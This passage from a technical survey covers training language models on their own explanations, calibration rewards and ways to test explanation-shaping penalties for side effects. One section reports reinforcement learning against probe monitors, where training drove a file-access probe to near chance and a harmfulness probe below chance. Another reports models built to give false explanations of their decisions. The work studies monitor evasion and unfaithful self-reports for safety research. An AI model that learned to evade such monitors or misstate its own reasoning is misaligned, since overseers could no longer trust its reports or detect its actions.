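
A gradient penalty on all the logits lowers geometric complexity, as do weight decay and several other common training choices. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) finds that changing geometric complexity also influences neural collapse, in which the representations of each class gather tightly around their centroid and the centroids spread out evenly. With a thousand classes, this arrangement has rank 999, far above the 128 that Masarczyk and colleagues measured. A shift toward neural collapse and a shift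 toward that lower rank, if either occurs, could therefore change a representation in quite different ways.

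## Training on written explanations

Language models can explain their answers in writing, and developers can train them on those explanations. A written explanation is part of the model's output, unlike an attribution, which software computes from the model afterwards. The same weights produce both the explanation and the answer.

### Text before the answer and text after it

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $e$ the explanation. A model that explains first has output probabilities of the form on the left, and one that answers first has the form on the right:

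$$p(e\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,e) \qquad\qquad p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y).$$

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the answer, so a different explanation can lead to a different answer. If the answer comes first, the explanation describes a decision already made, and rewriting it can't change that answer. But training on such explanations changes the model's weights, which can change its answers to later questions.

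In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models on reports of this second kind. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer. It got a reward of 1 if it either mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, and applied the loss only to the words of the explanation. The correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The explanations also became shorter.

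Before training, Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential, and they never updated those labels. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model's answers drifting to fit the old labels. They didn't measure this drift or any change in accuracy.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, did measure drift. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to state how its answer would change without the hint. The training labels described the original model's behaviour. Their loss was

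$$-\log p(e\mid q) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $q$ asks about the effect of the hint and $p_0$ is the original model. The second term keeps the answers close to the original ones. With this term, the model gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on about 86% of questions. With the explanation loss alone, it did so on only about 54%. Almost all the extra drift was in the answers to questions that included the hint. This is direct evidence that training on explanations can change answers, though it doesn't show that the answers became worse.

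The second term affected the explanations too. When the model trained with both terms behaved differently from the original, it described its own current behaviour 79% of the time, even though every label described the original. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer and the explanation shifted. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.89 with the second term and 0.53 without it. Holding the answers steady seems to make the explanation draw more on the computation that produces the answer.

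### Fine-tuning on explanations and answers

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* studies models that write an explanation before giving an answer. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 training questions from each of 18 datasets, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on the explanations and answers together. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on the answers alone.

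The loss is the negative log-probability of each token in the target text. It has no explicit $\lambda$, but the length of the explanation plays a similar role. If an explanation has 60 tokens and the answer has one, the explanation supplies 60 of the 61 terms in the loss.

Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell by 9.2 points, or 4.7 after a search for better training settings. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the explanations in three datasets with blank tokens of the same length. Accuracy returned to the baseline, so the harm came from the content of the explanations. In a sample of 100 new errors, the explanation was illogical or missed the point in 75 cases and merely restated the question in 23.

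To measure calibration, they sampled ten outputs per question and took the share that agreed on the most common answer as the model's confidence. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for the five datasets where explanations helped most, four of maths problems and one of science exam questions:

| Model | Answers only | Explanations and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
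| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Fine-tuning on answers alone severely damaged calibration on these tasks, and including explanations prevented the damage. Across the full set, ECE was lower with explanations on 12 of 18 datasets. The paper suggests that a model trained on short answers can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, and that a longer target makes this harder.

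Most of the variation between datasets follows accuracy, however. The fitted relationship is

$$\text{reduction in ECE} \approx 0.75 \times \text{gain in accuracy} + 0.046,$$

with a correlation of 0.97. If accuracy stays the same, ECE falls by about 0.05, and a loss of more than six points of accuracy cancels this benefit. The way the study measures confidence may also matter. A model that has learned only answers may repeat the same one ten times, while a model that writes a new explanation each time has more chances to reach a different answer. Its vote share could then reflect its uncertainty better even if training had no effect on the size of its logits.

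The researchers found a similar relationship in three other models, on six datasets. These models are all small by current standards, and the effects could differ in models that have already learned to reason at length.

### A reward that penalises confident errors

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to explain a meme and then decide whether it is hateful. The model gets rewards for following the required format and for a correct decision. A third reward depends on the entropy of the decision once the explanation is complete, which is zero if the model is certain and highest at 50–50. At their default settings, this reward is:

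| Decision | Confidence of at least 98.7% | Confidence of 89% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Between the two confidence levels, the reward changes in proportion to the entropy.

Mei and colleagues' reward depends only on the decision that follows the explanation, not on its wording, so a fluent explanation that leads to a confident mistake loses reward. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The choice of reward matters because optimising reasoning text for its appearance, such as how convincing a rater finds it, can make it less informative about the model's behaviour.

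Penalising confident errors doesn't by itself favour calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model can't tell a group of memes apart, and 70% of them are hateful. A calibrated model would give each one a 70% probability of being hateful. Since training samples the decision from these probabilities, the model would be right 58% of the time and its average entropy reward would be 0.08. Raising the probability to 98% would increase the entropy reward to 0.13 and also increase the accuracy reward.

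Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this problem with a reward based on the Brier score. The model states a confidence $q$ along with its answer and receives

$$c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 70% and 0.29 at 98%, so the honest figure earns more. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration and that this reward improved it.

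The accuracy term is essential. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model trained on maths problems with only the Brier score as its reward reached an ECE of 0.006 but an accuracy of 0.1%. It had apparently learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. When rewarded only for correctness, the same model reached 21% accuracy but an ECE of 0.49.

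Calibration improved in Mei and colleagues' experiments, although the reward doesn't guarantee this. The table also includes F1 scores from HatefulMemes, their main dataset. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, used here with only the format and accuracy rewards and the same amount of compute as ExPO-HM.

| Model size | Training | F1 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None | 52.5 | 0.525 | 0.590 |
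| | GRPO | 63.4 | 0.394 | 0.441 |
| | ExPO-HM | 74.7 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 65.9 | 0.301 | 0.335 |
| | GRPO | 74.5 | 0.221 | 0.287 |
| | ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 0.160 | 0.214 |

Mei and colleagues highlight the fall in the smaller model's Brier score from 0.590 before any training to 0.283. The score with GRPO was 0.441, so the improvement over GRPO is smaller. Always answering 50% on a yes-or-no task would score 0.25, which is still better than the smaller model's 0.283.

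Higher accuracy may account for much of the improvement. The ECE in each row is close to the model's probable error rate, as it would be if the model were nearly always certain. In the larger model after ExPO-HM, average entropy was 0.019 for right decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones. Both are below 0.1, the reward's cut-off for confidence, so the model was highly confident in most of its mistakes. GRPO was worse in one respect, because its wrong decisions had lower average entropy than its right ones. Calibration can also improve with little change in accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state its confidence lowered its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

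The design doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy reward either. ExPO-HM also trains the model on a moderation manual and teaches it to identify kinds of attack before it makes yes-or-no decisions. In the larger model, these two steps lowered the average entropy from 0.263 to 0.056, and the entropy reward lowered it further to 0.026. The calibration results cover only the complete method.

All the models in the table explained first, so the comparison can't show whether explaining helped calibration. Explaining did tend to reduce accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning without explanations gave F1 scores of 71.9 for the smaller model and 75.0 for the larger one, both higher than the scores for GRPO with explanations. Adding the moderation manual to GRPO raised the larger model's score to 75.8, and the complete method beat ordinary fine-tuning at both sizes.

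### Inspecting models trained to explain themselves

If training on explanations changes a model's internals, it might make them harder to inspect. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested this in *Pando* (2026) with 720 small language models whose decision rules they knew. Each model learned to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts, such as the car's price and colour. The true rule used one to four of these facts.

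A third of the models learned only the answers. Another third also learned to add a correct explanation after the answer, such as "yes, because" followed by the facts that mattered. The rest learned answers that followed the true rule, but explanations based on a false rule that used none of the same facts.

An auditor, itself a language model, saw ten questions with the model's answers. It also received either the model's own explanations or the output of one inspection tool. It then wrote down a rule, which a second language model used to predict the answers to 90 other questions. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions in percent:

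| Extra information | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Input gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, was about equally useful in all three groups, with differences well within the margin of error of about two points. The usefulness of the models' own explanations depended heavily on training. False explanations led the auditor to name facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% by chance. Relevance patching showed no significant bias towards those facts. Several other inspection tools gave little or no benefit in any group.

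These results suggest that training on explanations, even false ones, need not hide a model's decision rule from gradient-based tools. But the conditions favoured this result. The explanations came after the answers, and every training example included the correct answer, which preserved the behaviour much as Guo and colleagues' second term did. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights in a model with 2 billion parameters. Zhong and colleagues also discarded any model with less than 95% accuracy, so they would have missed cases where training on explanations lowered accuracy below that threshold.

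### Parallels with penalties on attributions

The best-supported parallel is that training a model to explain better can also change its answers, because the same weights produce both. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model trained to write maths solutions that another model could check was less accurate than one trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy is known as a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy when the model that solves the problem stays fixed and a separate model rewrites its solutions. Dreyer and colleagues used a similar safeguard for image classifiers, freezing the layers below the point where they applied their penalty.

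There is also good evidence that an explanation can change while the model still bases its answer on the same information. Ferreira and colleagues saw this when they supervised only the top layer's attention. The *Pando* models that were deliberately built to give false explanations are an extreme case.

The parallel with shortcuts is weaker. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models of six sizes to write explanations with their answers. This sometimes made the models more robust to shortcuts when training data were scarce, but tended to make them less robust when data were plentiful. Attention supervision also helped most on small datasets, but nobody has shown that the two effects have the same cause.

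Some of the evidence on plausibility and fidelity comes from prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one style of prompt made explanations look more like human ones but less faithful. This resembles the effect of a penalty that improves only plausibility, but it isn't evidence about training.

The comparison with shrinking logits is only an analogy. A model can lower a gradient penalty by shrinking its logits, but the usual loss on written explanations rises if the model becomes less certain of each correct word. None of these studies measured logit size, so their calibration results don't show that training on written explanations changes confidence in the way a gradient penalty can.

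## Detecting side effects before deployment

Most studies of explanation-shaping penalties measure only one or two of the properties that a penalty might change, so developers have to look for side effects in their own models. Researchers have published tests for most of these effects, but apparently nobody has combined them into one procedure. The table gives such a procedure, with the tests of a model's internals last. A "synthesis" step adapts or combines published methods, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

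| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the measurements and how large a difference would matter | Published for other experiments |
| 2. Train matched baselines and two control models | Published separately, combination is a synthesis |
| 3. Compare logit differences and fitted temperatures | Synthesis |
| 4. Compare accuracy and calibration, overall and by subgroup | Published metrics, use here is a synthesis |
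| 5. Attack the models in several ways, including without gradients | Published |
| 6. Test inputs with only the intended or only the shortcut evidence | Published |
| 7. Compare attributions from unguided methods | Published |
| 8. Compare representations, using variation between seeds as a yardstick | Published for ordinary models, use here is a synthesis |
| 9. Try to read important concepts at five monitoring levels | Published |
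| 10. Compare the models' learned features directly | Published for language models, use here is a synthesis |

### Baselines and controls

A matched baseline can show that the penalty changed something, but not which part of the penalty was responsible. Two controls help identify that part. The first keeps the penalty but gives it random targets, for example by pairing each image with another image's mask. Herrewijnen and colleagues used a similar control for attention supervision. The second penalises the size of the whole gradient and has no target. A sensible strength for this penalty gives the control about the same typical logit difference as the guided model.

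If all three penalised models differ from the baseline in the same way, general pressure towards small gradients is the likely cause. If only the guided model differs, the content of its targets probably matters. All four kinds of model need the same number of tuning trials, since a badly tuned baseline can make any penalty look good.

Developers who control the training data can also train on a version without the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues did this and found that guidance produced no noteworthy gain in accuracy. That makes it more likely that the gains on their other datasets came from correcting the shortcut, because a general benefit should have appeared on the clean data too.

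### Testing the outputs

For each test image, the developer records the margin between the top logit and the runner-up in both the baseline and the guided model, then compares the two. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change this margin. If the guided model's margins are about half the baseline's on nearly every image, the penalty has mostly changed the scale of the logits. If some images have lost their whole margin and others have kept it, the ranking of images by confidence has changed too, and no single temperature can restore it.

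Next, the developer should fit a temperature to each model on validation data, then measure ECE on separate test data before and after rescaling. The developer should repeat this for each important subgroup, such as patients from one hospital. Chance alone raises ECE in small subgroups. If a perfectly calibrated model made 100 predictions with about 90% confidence, its ECE would average 0.02 with all of them in one bin and 0.07 with ten narrow bins of ten predictions each. The developer should therefore compare models using the same examples and bins, and compare subgroups using similar sample sizes.

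Developers should test robustness with several attacks because gradient masking can make some of them fail. At a minimum, they should use a gradient attack with many steps and starting points, an attack that targets logit differences, adversarial examples made against the baseline model, and an attack that uses no gradients. A simple gradient-free attack changes a random patch of the image, keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead, and repeats. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect which changes it keeps. The attack can still stop too early, so the developer should increase the number of attempts until accuracy stops falling. Gradient masking is likely if the baseline's adversarial examples or gradient-free attacks succeed more often than gradient attacks. The developer should report the lowest accuracy under any attack, and should test robustness to random noise separately because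 Leavitt and Morcos found that it can move in the opposite direction from robustness to attacks.

### Testing what the model relies on

If a developer can separate the shortcut from the intended evidence, the most direct test is to show the model one without the other, as Dembinsky and colleagues did with clothing and coloured squares. For language models, editing the prompt is easier. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that automates this. One language model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, then runs 5 to 15 experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.

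In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B described a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the arguments a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that it had relied on the names.

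A complete investigation costs about $1–2 in fees. A developer could run the same edits on a guided model and its baseline, although the paper doesn't test this use. Thirty responses are enough to detect an effect as large as this one, but reliably detecting a 10-point difference between the effects in two models might take almost 800 responses from each model for each version of the prompt.

Unguided attributions are a useful second check. Following Ferreira and colleagues, the developer can measure how closely the guided model and a baseline agree on how they rank features, then compare this with the agreement between two baselines that differ only in their seed.

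An attribution has to explain the model's prediction, which isn't always the same as its raw output. Bin Zaqy and Bent built images in which one half could change only the length of the output arrow, while the prediction was the arrow's direction. Standard attribution still gave that half up to 72% of the total. They also tested networks that predict an object's orientation in three dimensions. Deleting the pixels found by attributing the full prediction moved the prediction 14.1° further on average than deleting those found by attributing the sum of the raw outputs. A simpler target that also ignored irrelevant changes in the output achieved almost none of this gain. Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore recommend checking separately that an attribution ignores such changes and that deleting the pixels it highlights changes the prediction.

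### Comparing representations with CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' activations at some layer, with one row per image and one column per activation. After shifting each column so that its average is zero, linear CKA is

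$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent calculation makes a table for each network of the inner products between every pair of images, which shows which images the network represents similarly. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the layers don't need to have the same number of activations.

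Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one number, doesn't change its CKA. If a penalty only halves the final representation, CKA is therefore still 1, even though the logits have roughly halved. CKA also stays at 1 if only the readout weights change.

CKA can also miss the removal of a concept. Suppose a representation has one activation of $\pm1$ for the type of bird and one of $\pm0.1$ for the background, with all four combinations equally common. If training erases the background activation, CKA with the original representation is still 0.99995. But if the original network's readout weights were 1 for the bird and 20 for the background, the background would have determined its output whenever the two conflicted. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, and a model can rely heavily on a direction with very little variance. *Grounding Representation Similarity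 with Statistical Testing* (2021) found this problem in real networks, where CKA failed to detect the deletion of components that affected accuracy.

The opposite error is also possible. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that one outlier can make nearly identical representations look unrelated. If one image's representation $\hat x$ moves further and further away while the other $n-1$ stay put, CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

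$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}, \qquad \text{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) is another measure of effective dimension, computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix. With 10,000 images, a PR of 100 and an outlier that started at average length, the limit is 0.001.

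Davari and colleagues also trained a network to have almost any CKA pattern between its own layers while keeping its outputs similar. The original network was 85.9% accurate, and versions trained to maximise or minimise the similarity between all layers were 85.5% and 85.4% accurate. They therefore recommend using several measures rather than CKA alone. One alternative, orthogonal Procrustes, rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), some studies found that this tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes comparing only the order of distances between points, which limits the influence of a few outliers however far they move.

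The number of images also affects CKA. With far more activations than images, the usual formula can give a value close to 1 even for unrelated representations, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and the two tables of image similarities look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can bring it close to zero.

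A single CKA value is hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary training runs differ. Training five baselines and five guided models gives 10 pairs of baselines and 25 pairs of a guided model with a baseline. If CKA averages 0.92 across the baseline pairs and 0.91 across the mixed pairs, the penalty may not have changed the geometry. If the second average is 0.80, the penalty probably did change it. The 25 mixed pairs are not independent, since each model appears in five of them. A suitable test shuffles the labels "guided" and "baseline" among the ten models and checks how often the difference between the two averages is at least as large as the real one.

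### Five levels of monitoring

CKA compares whole representations, but a developer may care about one concept, such as whether a request is harmful. Fel and colleagues define five ways to test whether a concept is still readable after training:

| Level | Test | What may differ from the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuse the original linear probe | Nothing |
| 2 | Train a new linear probe | Its direction |
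| 3 | Train a nonlinear probe | Its direction and type |
| 4 | Train a probe at another layer | Its direction, type and layer |
| 5 | Use another model to judge the input or output | Everything, including the model |

The level at which the concept becomes readable suggests what happened to it. If only the original probe fails, the concept has probably moved to another direction. If new linear probes fail but a nonlinear probe works, the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly, as it did after LEACE in the Waterbirds experiments. If only a probe at another layer works, the concept may be missing from the layer where training acted, or that layer may encode it in a form the nonlinear probe missed. Success at level 5 shows only that the text or image contains the information.

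Fel and colleagues used these levels in reinforcement-learning experiments that penalized a probe's score instead of an attribution. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to reach a target number by arithmetic. The answer was in a file the model was told not to open, and the probe detected attempts to open it. When training could lower the probe's score by changing the activations directly, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57% (chance is 50%). A new linear probe at the same layer scored 97–98%. When the score affected only the reward, the original probe's balanced accuracy was still 87–90%.

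Training can also make a monitor perform worse than chance. After Mistral-7B was trained for 400 updates against a probe for harmful answers, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New linear probes scored 0.83–0.87, and a nonlinear probe added only 0.02–0.04. Measuring how far a concept's direction has rotated cannot replace testing the probes. In another Mistral run, the direction of harmfulness turned by about 50°, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

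Level 1 makes sense only if the guided model started from the checkpoint on which the original probe was trained. If the models started from different random weights, the comparison has to begin at level 2, because their coordinates usually differ even without a penalty. None of the five levels tests reliance.

### Comparing learned features directly

A developer who doesn't know which concept to look for can compare the models' features, which is called model diffing. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features and tries to reconstruct both models' activations from it. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activations might be something the penalty added or removed. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many features flagged this way are actually shared by both models.

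Some recent designs address this by reserving features in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some of the dictionary's features for each model and shares the rest between them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sends the differences between the two models' activations through the reserved features, which helps it detect small changes from fine-tuning. The paper compares four methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow, known change. A method succeeded if it found a feature related to the change and adjusting that feature affected the model's behaviour as expected. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, while the earlier methods succeeded on four to six.

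Transcoder adapters learn a sparse approximation of how fine-tuning changed the computation in a network's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Every feature they find therefore corresponds to a change from fine-tuning, but they can compare a model only with its own fine-tuned version.

None of these papers tests explanation-shaping penalties. If the guided model and its baseline come from different seeds, a crosscoder may find many differences unrelated to the penalty, so the developer should also run a crosscoder on two baselines.

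A list of changed features also doesn't show how behaviour changed. Karvonen and colleagues gave another language model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the target model's response. None of the three tools they tested for reading the target model's activations improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely described how they were connected. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests with narrowly fine-tuned models, so they may still be useful for suggesting prompt edits to try.

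### An invented example

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia, with a penalty that keeps its saliency maps inside the lungs. It trains five seeds each of the guided model, the matched baseline and the two controls. The test set has 10,000 scans, 1,000 of them from portable machines. All the numbers are invented, and each is an average over five seeds:

| Measurement | Baseline | Guided | Random targets | Generic gradient penalty |
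|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median logit difference | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy, all scans | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fitted temperature | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ECE before rescaling | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| ECE after rescaling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy, portable scans | 81% | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, portable scans, after rescaling | 0 points | 18 points | 0 points | 0 points |

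The equal accuracy rules out a large overall loss. The logits shrank under all three penalties, so the masks' content is unlikely to be the main cause. A temperature of 0.5 removes the guided model's calibration error on average, so a developer who stopped there might conclude that the penalty had only changed the scale of the logits.

The guided model does worse on portable scans, however. It is right on 72% of them and 92% of the others, compared with 81% and 91% for the baseline. Both models are right on 90% of scans overall. After rescaling, the guided model gives every scan a confidence of about 90%. This makes it slightly underconfident on most scans and badly overconfident on the portable ones, but ECE puts all the scans in the same bin, where these errors cancel. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones falls from 0.55 to 0.50, a drop that would be easy to overlook.

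Neither control loses accuracy on portable scans, which rules out small gradients alone as the cause. The masks may exclude something the model needs on those scans. To find the cause, the developer could restore or hide different parts of the scans and compare the guided model's responses with the baseline's. A separate temperature of about 1.2 for portable scans would correct the model's confidence but not recover the lost accuracy.

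The scores from individual seeds also support a real difference. Suppose the baselines score 79%, 80%, 81%, 82% and 83% on portable scans, and the guided models score 70%, 70%, 72%, 73% and 75%. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five separate the scores this completely, so a label-shuffling test gives $p = 2/252 \approx 0.008$. The mean difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 12.

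### How many seeds and examples

This effect was large. For smaller ones, the number of seeds needed on each side is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect and $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The exact numbers are slightly higher for small samples. If accuracy varies by 2 points between seeds, a 4-point difference needs about 6 seeds per side, a 2-point difference 17 and a 1-point difference 64. Five seeds per side will miss many side effects that matter.

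More seeds don't make up for a small test set, since every run is tested on the same examples. When two models are tested on the same examples, the uncertainty in their accuracy difference depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 10% of examples, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,000 examples, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 8,000. The invented hospital has enough portable scans to detect a 9-point loss. With only 50 scans, the standard error might be about 5 points, and the loss could look like chance.

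To conclude that a side effect is absent, developers need the whole confidence interval to lie within a tolerance they chose in advance; a non-significant result isn't enough. If overall accuracy in the example varies by 0.3 points between seeds, the interval for the difference is about $\pm0.4$ points, which would meet a tolerance of 0.5 points but not one of 0.2.

Testing many properties also produces false alarms. With 20 independent measurements and no real effects, the chance of at least one result below $p=0.05$ is 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, requires $p<0.0025$ for each measurement. A label-shuffling test needs at least six seeds per side to meet this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008 with five seeds and 0.0022 with six. It takes less compute to treat the first set of models as exploratory, choose the one or two most worrying differences,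 and test only those on new seeds.

### Tools that return plausible but wrong numbers

More data won't help if the measurement is faulty. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six measurement failures that produced plausible numbers and no error message. One test was meant to check whether a direction lay within the part of the representation that encodes moral content, which the researcher had defined from several known moral directions. At the token where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request, known moral directions scored only 0.40–0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score there therefore couldn't show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

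In another failure, the comparison with random directions became useless because a single activation in Qwen2.5-7B held 59% of the variance. Nearly all the random directions therefore pointed along it and scored up to 0.92, so hardly any real direction could score clearly higher. A third calculation overstated the contributions of attention heads about threefold because it skipped a normalisation step in the model. The evidence comes from one research programme, which established each failure on only one or two of four models.

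Reblitz-Richardson recommends starting with positive controls, cases where the right answer is known. A developer can easily create some by planting side effects in a baseline model. For example, halving the baseline's logits should halve the fitted temperature and leave CKA at the final hidden layer unchanged. A test for shortcut reliance should flag a model trained on a planted shortcut. If a test misses a planted effect, a negative result from that test is little evidence that the guided model lacks the effect.

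Even when the tools work as intended, the results can depend on the analyst's choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. The experiment tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a standard task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and converted the resulting circuits into short claims about where the behaviour comes from. A claim resulted from 7,561 of the combinations, and two of these combinations chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim was that the behaviour comes from the early layers, and the second most common was that it comes from the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

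Standardising the most influential setting reduced disagreement only to 59%. The circuits were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, so they contained some information. The study covers one small model and one task, but it illustrates how an analyst who tries several settings could find almost any difference between a guided model and its baseline. Mahale limited this freedom by fixing the analysis plan and thresholds before the main experiment. A developer can do the same, and use identical settings for every model.

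Even a carefully chosen analysis can have more than one interpretation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability findings can serve as evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors would then look the same as one that responds to men, and only new examples could distinguish them. Similarly, a developer who believes that a guided model has stopped using a feature should predict how the model will respond to an untried edit, then test the prediction.

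### The cost for large models

The full design requires a lot of compute. Training five seeds for each of four kinds of model takes 20 runs. If each of the 15 penalised runs takes twice as long as an ordinary one, which can happen when the penalty uses second derivatives, the total is equivalent to 35 ordinary runs. Fel and colleagues ran only one seed per setting in their experiments on harmful answers, even though the models had just 7 and 8 billion parameters.

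Developers of large models can reduce the compute they need by applying the penalty only during fine-tuning. They can then start all the runs from one pretrained checkpoint, which also lets them use the original probe and transcoder adapters. However, variation between these runs reflects only differences in fine-tuning, and another pretrained model might respond differently to the penalty.

Developers can use smaller models to help choose settings for larger ones. In Fel and colleagues' work on sycophancy, the best penalty strengths for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters were within the same order of magnitude. Side effects may not carry over to larger models as well as settings do, and Fel and colleagues leave open whether concepts would remain as readable in the largest models and training runs. A developer who can train only one guided model and one baseline at full size can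 still test both on many inputs, but would have to estimate the variation between seeds from smaller models.
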